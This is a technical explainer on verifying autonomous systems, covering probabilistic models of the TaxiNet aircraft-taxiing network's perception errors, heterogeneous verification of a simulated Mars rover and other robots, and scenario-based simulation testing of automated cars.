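A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

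The aircraft must meet two safety requirements. It must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, or it leaves the taxiway. Its heading error must not exceed 35 degrees, because a larger error would make the aircraft difficult to manoeuvre.

The controller and the aircraft's motion are easy to model, but the camera is not. One position can produce countless images, and nobody has an equation that predicts them all. The network is also hard to analyse because it has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, whereas the collision avoidance networks that Julian and Kochenderfer verified take only a few numbers. Even a complete analysis of the network would not be enough, because engineers would still need to know which images it will receive.

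### A table of right and wrong estimates

Boeing supplied 11,108 images for which the aircraft's true position and heading were known. The researchers divided the taxiway into five lanes, each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings into three ranges of about 23 degrees each: left, straight and right. They ran the network on every image and counted its estimates. The counts for heading were as follows.

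| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Developers call such a table a confusion matrix and routinely use one to evaluate a network. The first row covers 7,035 images, and dividing each of its three counts by that total gives the probabilities used in the model. When the modelled aircraft is heading straight, the estimate is "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021.

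A second table does the same for position. Overall, the network identified the correct lane in 62% of the images and the correct heading range in 70%. It rarely confused left with right when estimating position, doing so eight times, but it estimated "left" for 211 of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft was heading right. The paper nevertheless describes the network as free of blatant errors such as confusing left with right.

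The size of the tables depends only on the number of lanes and headings, so the same method works for a network of any size.

### Three wrong moves

The tables and simple models of the controller and the aircraft together form a discrete-time Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. In each round, the model draws an estimated lane and heading at random from the tables, the controller chooses a turn, and the aircraft moves to its next lane and heading. The model checker PRISM, which Webster and colleagues used for their handover robot, calculates the probability of breaking each requirement.

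The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. It can leave the taxiway in three moves:

1. It turns right by mistake. The controller does this if the estimates are "centre" and "heading left" (0.842 × 0.304), or if they put the aircraft left of the line and not heading right (0.010 × 0.979). The total probability is 0.266. The aircraft is now in the lane to the right of the centre, heading right.
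2. The controller should turn left, but wrong estimates make it go straight on with probability 0.199. The aircraft enters the outermost lane.
3. The controller goes straight on again, with probability 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.91%. The mirror-image route on the left has a probability of 0.006%, mainly because the network recognises a left heading 96% of the time and a right heading only 52% of the time. A developer could conclude that the network needs more training on images in which the aircraft heads right.

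### A run-time check on the images

The researchers also added a run-time check that rejects images on which the network is likely to err. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns in the network's internal values that accompany errors. One pattern, a combination of eight conditions, matched 755 of these images, and the network's error exceeded 1 metre or 5 degrees on every one.

If an image matches one of the chosen patterns, the camera takes another picture. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed the check. Among those, the network identified the lane correctly 66% of the time and the heading 76% of the time.

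Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the resulting probabilities without printing the values, but they published their code, which gives these figures:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far within 3 moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 moves | about 21% | about 14% |
| Turns too far within 29 moves | about 25% | about 13% |

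A run ends at the first violation, so the two risks can be added together. Within 29 moves, the modelled aircraft breaks one of the requirements about 46% of the time without the check and 27% of the time with it. The model leaves out speed, so a move has no fixed length and these figures are not risks per journey.

The model probably overstates the benefit of the check. It lets the aircraft stand still while the camera tries again, but a real aircraft would keep rolling. Like the first model of the handover robot, it also treats repeated attempts as independent, so ten rejections in a row occur only about three times in 100 million. In low sun, for example, the real system would probably abort more often.

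### Confidence intervals

The probabilities in the tables are estimated from a limited number of images. To find out how much this affects the calculated risk, the researchers used a tool called FACT. It replaces each probability with an unknown, derives a formula for the overall risk, and finds the lowest and highest risk consistent with the image counts at a chosen confidence level.

The intervals were narrower with the check than without it. For the 0.9% risk of leaving the taxiway, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.0%. FACT's intervals are more conservative because they account for errors in all the probabilities at once. FACT's calculation is so slow that the researchers could not get beyond three moves within two hours, whereas PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second for 29 moves.

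To reach even three moves, they had to treat errors that never appeared in the data as impossible. For example, the network never placed the aircraft on the right in any of the 398 images where it was in the outermost left lane. The true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.75%, and the error could steer the aircraft off the taxiway. Including the unobserved errors made very little difference in a smaller calculation, but that calculation covered only two moves, which is too few for the aircraft to reach an outermost lane and then act on a wrong estimate there.

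### What the tables assume

Sampling error is probably the smallest problem. The intervals also depend on assumptions about the images, the lanes and the timing of errors, and FACT tests none of these.

The images for each lane and heading must be typical of what the camera will show there. Too few difficult images make the calculated risk too low, and too many make it too high. The number of images per lane matters less, because the researchers calculated each row of the table separately. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that an advantage of separate calculation is that a new controller does not change the error rate at each position, even if it sends the aircraft to different positions. With wide lanes the advantage is only partial, since a new controller may also keep the aircraft in a different part of the same lane.

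The lanes and heading ranges are coarse, which can bias the result in either direction. An aircraft 1.5 metres right of the line and pointing 11 degrees to the right counts as "centre, straight". In the model, it stays there for as long as the controller goes straight on, but a real aircraft would be about 3.4 metres from the line after rolling another 10 metres. The model leaves out this drift, so it is not an over-approximation and can miss a fault. It can also exaggerate a small error. If the true distance is 1.5 metres, an estimate of 1.7 counts as an error because the boundary between two lanes lies at 1.6. The modelled aircraft may then turn and change lanes, although a 20-centimetre error need not have any serious effect.

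The model also draws each estimate independently of the previous one, which matters because failures come from several errors in a row. In the model, the risk of turning too far within two moves is about 1%. If the network instead always repeated its first estimate, any wrong turn on the first move would lead to a second in the same direction, taking the heading past 35 degrees. The probability of a wrong first turn is 39%, so the risk would also be 39%. Real errors are not this persistent, but consecutive pictures taken in the same light look alike, so the model probably understates the risk over a few moves.

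Studies of cars support this concern. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle and sometimes failed to detect it. Once the car detected the vehicle about 75% of the time, detecting it more often no longer prevented collisions. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car turning left across traffic. If rain or snow repeatedly disturbs its measurements of an oncoming car's position, it may misjudge that car's speed and turn into its path. An error rate for single images does not measure how often such a sequence of errors occurs.

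Păsăreanu and colleagues also treat errors in position and heading as independent within each picture. They mention a simple remedy, using one table for all 15 combinations of lane and heading.

### Separate tables for bright and dark

Finally, the 2023 analysis assumes that conditions stay the same. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading range correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones.

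They built a separate table for each condition, using the 15 combinations of lane and heading. They calculated the risk of breaking either requirement over two stretches of 20 moves. The figures are for the worst starting conditions in which the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of being on the centre line and heading straight.

| First 20 moves | Next 20 moves | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
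| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. If half of all journeys were bright throughout and half dark throughout, the average risk would be 29%, close to the figure from the single table. So errors that occur together are more dangerous over a few moves but do not necessarily raise the average risk over a long journey. They affect fewer journeys, and further errors make no difference once an aircraft has left the taxiway.

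To combine the results for different stretches, Watson and colleagues summarise each kind of stretch once. For each starting state, the summary gives the probability b of a violation and the probabilities A of ending in each of the other states. The risk over two stretches is then

b₁ + A₁b₂,

which is the risk of failing in the first stretch plus the risk of surviving it and failing in the second. The summaries for bright and dark took 80 seconds to compute, and engineers can reuse them for any sequence.

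If the sequence is unknown, engineers can use a proof rule instead. They look for a condition φ on the aircraft's likely position with two properties. If φ holds at the start of a stretch, the risk in that stretch is at most ε, whether it is bright or dark. And if the aircraft survives the stretch, φ holds again at the end. The risk over any k stretches, in any order, is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

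For TaxiNet, the researchers proved this with ε = 0.306, which limits the risk to 52% over two stretches and 67% over three. The condition excludes some of the starting positions that the table above allows, so these figures are not directly comparable with the table's. For bright stretches alone, they proved it with ε = 0.01, which limits the risk over ten stretches to 9.6%.

The same method works for other kinds of conditions. The researchers treated left turns, right turns and straights as separate conditions for a simulated model race car with a laser scanner. The risk was 34% over four left turns and 7% over four right turns, so the car would be much safer on a clockwise track.

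An expert still has to list the conditions and collect images for each. The method covers switches between bright and dark but not the gradual change at dusk. Watson and colleagues advise readers to take the high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models of the aircraft and the car are very simplified.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Another way to allow for uncertainty is to replace each probability in the table with a range. The result is an interval Markov decision process, for which PRISM can calculate the lowest and highest possible risk.

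Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, used this approach for a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They divided the distance to the obstacle into ranges and calculated a confidence interval for the probability of detection in each range. They then widened each confidence interval, since the network may detect an obstacle more often at the near end of a range than at the far end. To estimate this difference, they fitted a smooth curve to the detection rate at all distances.

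They tested the method in a driving simulator, with the car starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It crashed in 330 of 500 runs, a safety rate of 34%. The range calculated from the widened intervals always contained the measured rate, no matter how coarsely the distances were divided. Without the widening, the range contained it only when the divisions were fine. A model with single probabilities, like the TaxiNet tables, never gave a range that contained it.

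This is strong evidence against treating single probabilities as exact. With the widened intervals, however, coarse divisions make the calculated range very wide, and the guarantee holds only if the fitted curve does not underestimate how much the detection rate changes. The model also still draws each detection independently.

Even a cautious range may be wrong at a new airport or in a new season. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check whether it still applies. Engineers first prove a minimum probability of safety for a model that gives each error rate as a range. They then collect data in the new surroundings and calculate how likely the new error rates are to lie within the old ranges. Suppose the range for one error is 29% to 32%. If the network makes that error in 60 of 100 new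 images, the new rate is almost certainly outside the range, and the proof no longer applies. Wider ranges are more likely to remain valid, but engineers can prove only a lower probability of safety with them. So far, the researchers have tested the method on two simple simulated tasks.

Scarbro and Mangal use ranges for TaxiNet's error rates while the aircraft is moving. Their program, called a shield, tracks how likely the aircraft is to be in each state, given all the estimates so far. It blocks any turn that could be too risky for error rates within the ranges. In simulated runs of 20 moves, 25.5% failed with this shield and 35.5% with a similar one based on single probabilities, when both were set to minimise failures. But the range-based shield more often blocked every possible action, which left the aircraft stuck. It completed 53% of runs safely and the other completed 49%, a difference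 that could be due to chance, as each shield had only 200 runs.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured results because it multiplies together the minimum probabilities that each move is safe. If each move is at least 95% likely to be safe, the guarantee for 20 moves is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

### Sets of possible errors

Engineers can also leave out the probabilities and record only which errors are possible. A proof then has to cover every sequence of those errors, including one in which the network makes the same mistake a hundred times in a row, so the proof does not need to assume that errors are independent.

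For TaxiNet, this is too strict to give a useful verdict. Each wrong estimate on the three-move route off the taxiway is possible, so the answer is "unsafe", without indicating whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Scarbro and Mangal also tested a shield that records only which states are possible, and it blocked almost every run from the start. It treats a state with a probability of 0.01% the same as one with a probability of 49%, and it could not find a turn that was safe in every possible state.

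*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes that TaxiNet's estimates can be wrong in any way, then automatically derives which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. This makes the worst-case analysis more useful, because engineers can test the network against the resulting requirement. However, the method does not measure the risk if the network sometimes violates that requirement.

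A smaller set of errors makes more proofs possible, but the real errors may lie outside it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a program that corrects a simulated car's perception, using sets of possible true states learned from data. The car was safe in all 54 test scenarios with perfect perception, but in only 9 with its real perception software. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the true state was outside the learned set at some point, so the safety proof did not apply.

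Another option is to put the images back into the model. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the camera with a small neural network that generates an image from the vehicle's state and from physical conditions such as lighting. Engineers set a range for each condition, and the verification covers every combination within those ranges. Conditions can change or stay the same at each step. The model therefore includes constant darkness, which avoids the independence assumption, but it also includes light that flickers unrealistically, which can cause false alarms.

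For an emergency braking task with colour images, the method either proved safety or found a failure for more than 80% of the possible starting states. No earlier method had produced any results for that task. For aircraft taxiing, the researchers tested only how closely the generated images matched held-out ones. They matched more closely than an earlier generator's images did, but a proof would apply to the real aircraft only as far as the generated images resemble what its camera records.

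*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) presents a method that gives a robot's planner a small set of possible states whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. The planner can then ignore very unlikely states without relying on a single estimate. But a 95% threshold does not guarantee that the set contains the true state 95% of the time. The method multiplies the probabilities of separate features, much as the first TaxiNet model did for position and heading, and the total is wrong if their errors tend to occur together.

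## Rovers and robot teams whose parts need different models

The TaxiNet researchers could combine the network's errors, the controller and the aircraft's motion in one Markov chain because they had reduced each to a few states. For a larger robot, a single model of every part is usually too big to analyse or leaves out too much to be useful. Engineers therefore check each part with a method that suits it, and then have to work out what the separate results establish about the whole robot.

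A system is heterogeneous if its parts, or the members of a team, differ so much that they need different kinds of model. A single machine may combine a planner that chooses among a few actions, a neural network that interprets images, and a controller that turns the wheels. A team may pair a drone that looks for a route with a rover that drives along it. The drone's model must include wind and the rover's must include slopes, while both must include a common map and the messages the robots exchange.

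### Stopping ten feet from a pedestrian

Leahy and colleagues illustrate the problem with the requirement that a vehicle stop at least ten feet (3.05 m) from any pedestrian it sees. The vehicle has to perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop, and carry out the decision. Suppose that the vehicle is the robot from the braking example, driving at 1 m/s with brakes that deliver at least 0.8 m/s². Engineers might obtain these three results:

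| Part | Suitable model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Error rates measured on images | The network recognises 99% of pedestrians at a distance of 4.2 m |
| Deciding | States and transitions | Whenever the program believes that a pedestrian is ahead, it orders a stop |
| Acting | Equations of motion | After the order, the robot stops within 0.625 m |

Even together, these results do not establish the requirement. The first concerns images and allows for some misses. The second concerns the program's beliefs, which may be wrong, and would still hold if the order came a minute late. The third covers only what happens after the order, regardless of where the pedestrian is.

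Leahy and colleagues consider verification feasible at any one of these levels but difficult across them. They want more research on verification across levels before engineers make claims about a whole system. Legal and ethical requirements, which are even more abstract, make such verification harder. For conventional machines, engineers turn an overall safety target into reliability targets for the sensors, the actuators and the control system. The working group expects this practice will have to change for machines that interpret what they sense and plan their own actions.

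### Four methods for a simulated Mars rover

People on Earth make most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover, and their messages take 4 to 24 minutes to arrive. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) took an existing simulation of Curiosity and added a program that decides where the rover goes. The simulation uses ROS, a widely used framework in which a robot's separate programs exchange messages.

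The simulated rover patrols three waypoints, A, B and C. It should skip any waypoint with high radiation until the level falls, and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind. The researchers assumed that the battery never runs out. They divided the verification as follows.

| Part | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Decision program | AJPF, a model checker | After ordering a move to A, the program eventually believes that the rover is at A |
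| Response to sensor data | Dafny, a program verifier | The rover is never at B while the radiation there is too high |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Every command eventually gets a result |
| The running simulation | Monitors | If wind and radiation readings are both below 5, the program classes conditions as "fine" |

The decision program consists of beliefs, goals and plans, like the agents that generated tests for the handover robot. AJPF, an extension of Java PathFinder, checks such programs directly, so the researchers did not have to translate this one. But AJPF can check only properties of an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions, so it is unsuitable for checking messages between other programs. To check those messages, the researchers built a model from the ROS code in CSP, a notation for processes that communicate.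 They also wrote a Dafny model of how the rover responds to wind and radiation.

Cardoso and colleagues report properties that held but no faults. Their study shows that engineers can apply all these methods to one robot, but not how many faults the combination would find. Webster and colleagues had used several methods on the same handover, so a disagreement could expose a mistake in one of the models. On the rover, each method mostly checks a different part, so fewer of the results could contradict each other.

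The properties also do not automatically combine into a guarantee about the whole rover. AJPF's result concerns the rover's belief that it has reached A. If the wheels slip and the rover estimates its position from how far they have turned, it can hold that belief several metres from A. The program also needs a message from the wheels before it can believe that it has arrived. The CSP model shows that a result always comes, but that result could be a message that the rover is stuck.

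The Dafny property depends on a description of how radiation at B decays over time. If the radiation rose suddenly while the rover was there, no choice of waypoint could prevent a violation.

Only the monitors directly link a formal model to the running system. The ROSMonitoring tool places a monitor between two programs so that every relevant message passes through it. The monitor checks whether the readings and their classification match the assumptions in the Dafny model, much as Ferrando and colleagues' monitor checked the cruise control's inputs. It checks only the current run, but it can stay in place once the robot is in use.

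After a monitor detects a mismatch, the system still needs a way to respond. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects a vehicle's brakes getting weaker. The vehicle could brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions, but the monitor cannot select among these responses. Engineers have to design the fallback behaviour and verify it as well.

Cardoso and colleagues leave linking all the results in one framework to future work. *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) had already outlined one way to do this. It states each program's assumptions and guarantees in first-order logic, a standard language for precise statements about objects and their properties, and uses these statements to guide the program's verification, whether by proof or by testing. For the rover, the decision program might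 assume that the wheels' software reports an arrival only when the rover is within a metre of the waypoint. Verifying the wheels' software would then include showing that it guarantees this.

### Conditions for combining results

In *Supporting Heterogeneity in Cyber-Physical Systems Architectures*, Rajhans, Bhave and colleagues work out when results from different kinds of model can be combined into a result about the whole system. Their main example is a system that helps drivers at a stop sign cross a highway safely. A car on the highway approaches at 20 to 30 m/s, and the waiting car may set off only while that car is more than 300 m away. The two cars must never be in the crossing area at the same time.

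Three small models are enough for a car that drives straight across:

1. The first contains only the oncoming car's motion. At 30 m/s, it needs 10 seconds to cover 300 m, so it certainly takes at least 9.
2. The second contains only the waiting car's motion. It has to travel 4.5 m from a standstill, accelerating at 0.25 m/s² or more, which takes at most √(2 × 4.5 / 0.25) = 6 seconds. It certainly clears the area within 8.
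3. The third contains no distances or times, only the order of events. A model checker shows that the waiting car never sets off after the oncoming car has passed the 300 m mark.

If the waiting car sets off, it does so before the other car passes the mark, and it is gone within 8 seconds. The other car arrives after at least 9 seconds. No single model contains enough information to show that the waiting car will be gone before the other arrives.

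In the notation used earlier, R is the set of runs of the real system and B the set of runs that break the requirement. Let Mᵢ be the real-world runs that are compatible with model i, and Gᵢ the runs that satisfy the property proved for that model. The argument is then

R ⊆ M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ M₃ ⊆ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ G₃,

and the last set must contain no run in B. The first step requires every model to be an over-approximation of the real system. The second step consists of the three separate proofs. The final comparison with B is the part that engineers most easily skip, because it belongs to none of the models.

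"Compatible" needs an exact definition, since the third model represents the oncoming car only as far away, close or in the intersection. Engineers have to state which positions correspond to each word, and models that share an event have to place it at the same position. If one model put the change from "far" to "close" at 300 m and another put it at 200 m, the waiting car could set off when the oncoming car was only 200 m away. At 30 m/s, the oncoming car would arrive in less than 7 seconds, so the guarantee of 9 seconds would no longer hold.

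Each model can also cover just part of the system's behaviour. The waiting car may turn right and join the traffic instead of crossing it, so Rajhans and colleagues use one model for crossing and another for merging. This works if every run of the real system is covered by at least one model and each model meets the full requirement for the runs it covers.

They say that the proof for merging is similar, but their model's numbers do not support this. A merging car has to travel 170 m to clear the conflict zone, which takes 13 seconds at the minimum acceleration of 2 m/s². The oncoming car can arrive after 10 seconds, when the merging car has travelled only 100 m. This violates the requirement as written, but the cars would not collide. The merging car is already moving at 20 m/s by then, so the other car would close only about 25 m of the gap before their speeds matched. The requirement is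 therefore stricter than it needs to be.

### Two correct proofs and a false conclusion

Engineers cannot compare a model with every run of the real system, so they also compare the models' assumptions with one another. Rajhans and colleagues mention a safety model with an assumed communication delay of at most 0.5 seconds, and a separate model of the wireless network used to calculate the longest possible delay. The two are consistent only if the calculated delay is no longer than 0.5 seconds.

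The robot that must stop ten feet from a pedestrian shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose its camera now detects every pedestrian at 4.2 m and radios a warning to the brakes.

| Model | Assumption | Proved result |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | The warning takes at most 0.5 s | The robot stops at least 3.07 m from the pedestrian |
| Messages | Each attempt takes 0.25 s, and at most three in a row fail | Every warning arrives |

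Both proofs are correct. In the first, the robot travels 0.5 m before braking and 0.625 m while braking. In the second, the fourth attempt always succeeds. An engineer who reads only the last column could conclude that the robot always stops more than ten feet away.

But a warning that needs four attempts takes one second. The robot then travels 1.625 m and stops 2.575 m from the pedestrian, or about 8.4 feet. The message model included all the real behaviour, but the motion model left out every run with a delay of more than half a second. Adding the one-second delay to the motion model would show that the camera has to detect pedestrians from almost 4.7 m.

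Even consistent assumptions can be wrong. If both models had used a delay of 0.5 seconds, the robot would still have stopped too close. Somebody has to measure the radio delay or monitor it in use.

Models of the same machine can even differ in the parts and connections they include. Rajhans and colleagues describe a quadcopter with four models, one each for its control signals, the forces on it, its onboard software and its electronics. They compare the parts and connections in each model with a shared diagram of the aircraft. If a model contains a connection that the diagram does not allow, its results may apply to a different aircraft. The comparison is automatic, but it checks only structure, so it would not have found the inconsistent delays.

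### A verified plan and a tested controller

In *Model-Based Policy Synthesis and Test-Case Generation for Autonomous Systems*, Gu and Enoiu split the problem into two layers. They prove the upper layer correct and test the lower one. Their example, from Volvo Construction Equipment, is an autonomous quarry where a wheel loader fills a truck with stones, and the truck carries them to one of two primary crushers and then to a secondary crusher.

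The upper layer chooses a policy, a set of rules for what each vehicle does next in each situation. Its model is a timed game in which the truck chooses when to start a journey or task, and the environment determines when it ends, within a minimum and maximum time. A tool from the UPPAAL family finds a policy that completes the mission however long each step takes within those limits. The model leaves out speed, steering and the shape of the path.

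In the lower layer, a controller steers the truck along a detailed path. The truck's motion is nonlinear and its surroundings are uncertain, which makes a proof extremely difficult, so Gu and Enoiu generate tests. Each test is a path, given to the controller as a series of points at regular intervals. They generate the paths in four steps:

1. Extend the model so that it also chooses a speed and a direction at each interval.
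2. Use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to learn good choices. A path might earn a reward if the truck comes to a complete stop at its destination by the time the policy expects it there.
3. Run the model checker on the learned choices. It confirms that every path starts and ends each action in step with the policy, and that every path completes the mission. It also identifies choices that no such path needs, which are then removed.
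4. Feed the paths to the controller. Record a fault whenever the truck strays too far from its path and does not return within a set time.

The third step checks the learning algorithm's results, so the method does not rely on the algorithm being right. This step also ensures that the two layers use the same assumptions about how long each action takes.

The system under test was a Java program that simulated the truck and its controller. The researchers tried three intervals between points.

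| Interval | Time to generate ten tests | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 s | 1 |
| 5 | 4.2 s | 2 |
| 1 | 26.4 s | 11 |

The finer paths took little effort and revealed far more faults, so the coarse ones left out something important. The controller tended to lose control at sharp turns, which widely spaced points can smooth out. However, the 11 faults are 11 places where the truck strayed too far, and a single weakness in the controller could account for all of them. A path with more points may also provide more places where a fault can be counted. The study does not compare the generated paths with random or handwritten ones.

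The model limits the test paths to ones a truck can follow, for instance by setting a maximum speed. If it allowed turns that no truck could make, even a perfect controller would fail those tests, and the failures would be false alarms.

The failures also matter for the upper layer, because the proof that the policy completes the mission applies to the truck only while the truck stays close enough to its path. In the tests, it sometimes strayed too far. Eder and colleagues propose a different division of work for trains, with complete tests for each module followed by simulated journeys of the whole train.

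### Two guards and an intruder

Testing a team adds the problem of getting tests to several robots at once. *Model-Based Testing Framework for Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems* (Kanter, 2020) presents the TestIt toolkit and demonstrates it on two simulated robots that guard one floor of a university building, with a third robot playing an intruder. The software under test plans the guards' patrols and detects the intruder.

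The model is a set of timed automata, with two for each robot. One chooses the robot's next waypoint, out of 86, and the other moves the robot there. The guards prefer the neighbouring waypoint they have visited least, while the intruder chooses at random. A move takes between a minimum and a maximum time and sometimes fails. A guard detects the intruder if the intruder is at the waypoint the guard is heading for. The model leaves out exact positions and the guards' laser scanner readings.

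Before generating any tests, Kanter used a model checker to find out whether the guards could detect the intruder. Detection was certain only with at least three guards that moved at least three times as fast as the intruder and failed to reach a waypoint less than 5% of the time. With two guards as fast as the intruder, detection was possible but not certain, which was enough to go on to generating tests. This weaker result shows only that some run of the model leads to detection, so tests on the simulated robots were still needed to show that the guards could detect the intruder.

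The test inputs go only to the intruder. An adapter program converts each waypoint from the model into coordinates, sends them to the intruder's navigation software, and reports when the robot has arrived. The guards patrol autonomously, and a small program on each guard's computer records which lines of the guard's code have run. The test therefore influences the guards only through what they encounter, just as the tests of the handover robot worked through a simulated person.

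TestIt first explores by running the model and logging the lines of code that run during each move. If a line ran on one of the two occasions when the intruder made a particular move, the toolkit gives that line a probability of 0.5 for that move. It then looks several moves ahead and picks the move that begins the most promising route to lines the current test has not yet covered. After each move, it updates the calculation with the lines that ran.

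In 500-second tests, the guided intruder reached 100% coverage of the detection software. Random choices did only slightly better on average than deliberately bad choices, which kept the intruder circling in a corner where no guard had ever detected it.

Kanter counted only lines that had already run during exploration, which makes the 100% less impressive. The guided tests quickly returned to a situation already in the logs, an encounter near one guard's starting point. This is useful for reproducing a rare event, but it does not show that the method finds new ones. The study did not measure how many faults the tests found.

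Simulations can also run in parallel. With up to four sets of cloud servers, logged data grew roughly in proportion to the number of sets. Kanter points out that coverage may grow more slowly, since tests that start from the same position repeat some of the same moves.

The guards have similar components, so the test covers a team of robots but hardly a mixed one. Giving each robot its own pair of automata would allow a drone to replace one guard, but the drone would need a different movement model and probably a different adapter. If the tests had to control several robots from different places, delays between the testing computers could also change the result. Kanter therefore adds these delays to the model and repeats the checks before running the tests. The thesis also includes an algorithm that splits one central test into local tests, and a technique for proving that the local tests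 together behave like the original.

### Evidence from 195 studies

Few studies of robot verification give strong evidence that their methods work in practice. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, 2022 manuscript) reviews 195 studies, selected from 10,735 found in three academic databases. Only 20 of the methods had been evaluated in an industrial setting. About half of the academic case studies used small models, which often do not represent real systems.

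Many papers gave no rigorous measure of how well their method worked. Those that did mostly used general measures such as the number of failures, the number of states or the verification time. These are easy to compare between tools, but a shorter verification time is little evidence that the model contained the faults that matter for a particular robot. Araujo and colleagues also found too few common benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell whether one method finds more faults than another.

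Researchers most often wrote requirements in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the rover eventually reaches A". Most modelled behaviour with some form of state machine, often with added times, probabilities or continuous motion. PRISM, UPPAAL and the robot simulator Gazebo were among the most widely used tools, and they also appear in the studies of the handover robot, the Mars rover and the quarry truck.

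Research on underwater and space robots was especially scarce. The case studies included one mixed team, a drone that cooperates with a land vehicle. Its developers modelled the cooperation as a state machine with added data and checked that tests could reach all the relevant states. Testers can use such a model to check whether the two vehicles follow the agreed steps, but they would still need separate models for the drone's flight and the vehicle's driving.

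## Automated cars tested in simulated traffic

A car on public roads can meet more situations than anyone could list, so road tests alone cannot establish whether it is safe. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey from October 2026, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that automated cars have a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A software change can require new evidence. Engineers therefore do much of their testing in simulated traffic. Their tests omit most possible situations and run in simulators that leave out much of the physical world.

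### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Engineers describe driving tests at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "on a motorway, a slower car moves into the automated car's lane just ahead of it" (a cut-in). A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a specific value, which a simulator needs to run the test.

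| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 21 to 40 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the other car | 16 to 35 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5 to 100 m | 15 m |
| Hardest braking the road allows | 3 to 7.75 m/s² | 3 m/s² (wet) |

In the concrete scenario, the automated car approaches the other car at 8 m/s. Suppose the automated car reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes as hard as the road allows, while the other car keeps its speed. The gap shrinks by 4 m before the braking starts and by 8²/(2 × 3) = 10.67 m while the automated car slows to the other car's speed. That uses up 14.67 m of the 15 m gap, so the automated car passes the test with 33 cm to spare.

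Engineers cannot test every value in a range, so they test values at fixed steps. With steps of 1 m/s for the speeds, 5 m for the gap and 0.25 m/s² for the braking, each parameter has 20 values, and the logical scenario produces 20⁴ = 160,000 concrete ones. If each takes 30 seconds to simulate, one computer needs 56 days to run them all. Keeping every fourth value leaves 5 per parameter and 5⁴ = 625 tests, which take just over five hours. Adding a fifth parameter, such as how hard the other car brakes after the cut-in, would increase the full set to 3.2 million tests, which would take three years, and the smaller set to 3,125 tests, which would take 26 hours.

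The smaller set contains gaps of 5, 25, 45, 65 and 85 m, so it would miss a fault that makes the automated car's sensors lose track of a car only when it enters the lane 10 to 20 m ahead. The full set includes 24,000 tests in which a car enters at that distance.

The chance that the smaller set misses a fault depends on how much of each range the fault affects. The table assumes that the fault affects a few neighbouring values of each of the four parameters and could lie anywhere in the ranges. It also gives the chance of a miss for 625 tests picked at random from the 160,000.

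| Neighbouring values affected | Failing tests in the full set | Found by 625 evenly spaced tests | Found by 625 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 | 5% | 6% |
| 3 | 81 | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 256 | 100% | 63% |

Even spacing guarantees that the tests find the largest of these faults. It works poorly when a fault depends on one parameter alone, like the lost tracking, because the tests use the same five gaps 125 times each. Random tests would almost certainly include a gap between 10 and 20 m. Engineers can also start with the coarse set and add tests wherever neighbouring tests give different verdicts. This locates the boundary between safe and unsafe cut-ins more precisely but misses a small group of failures surrounded by passes.

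### Generating scenarios from a model of road and traffic

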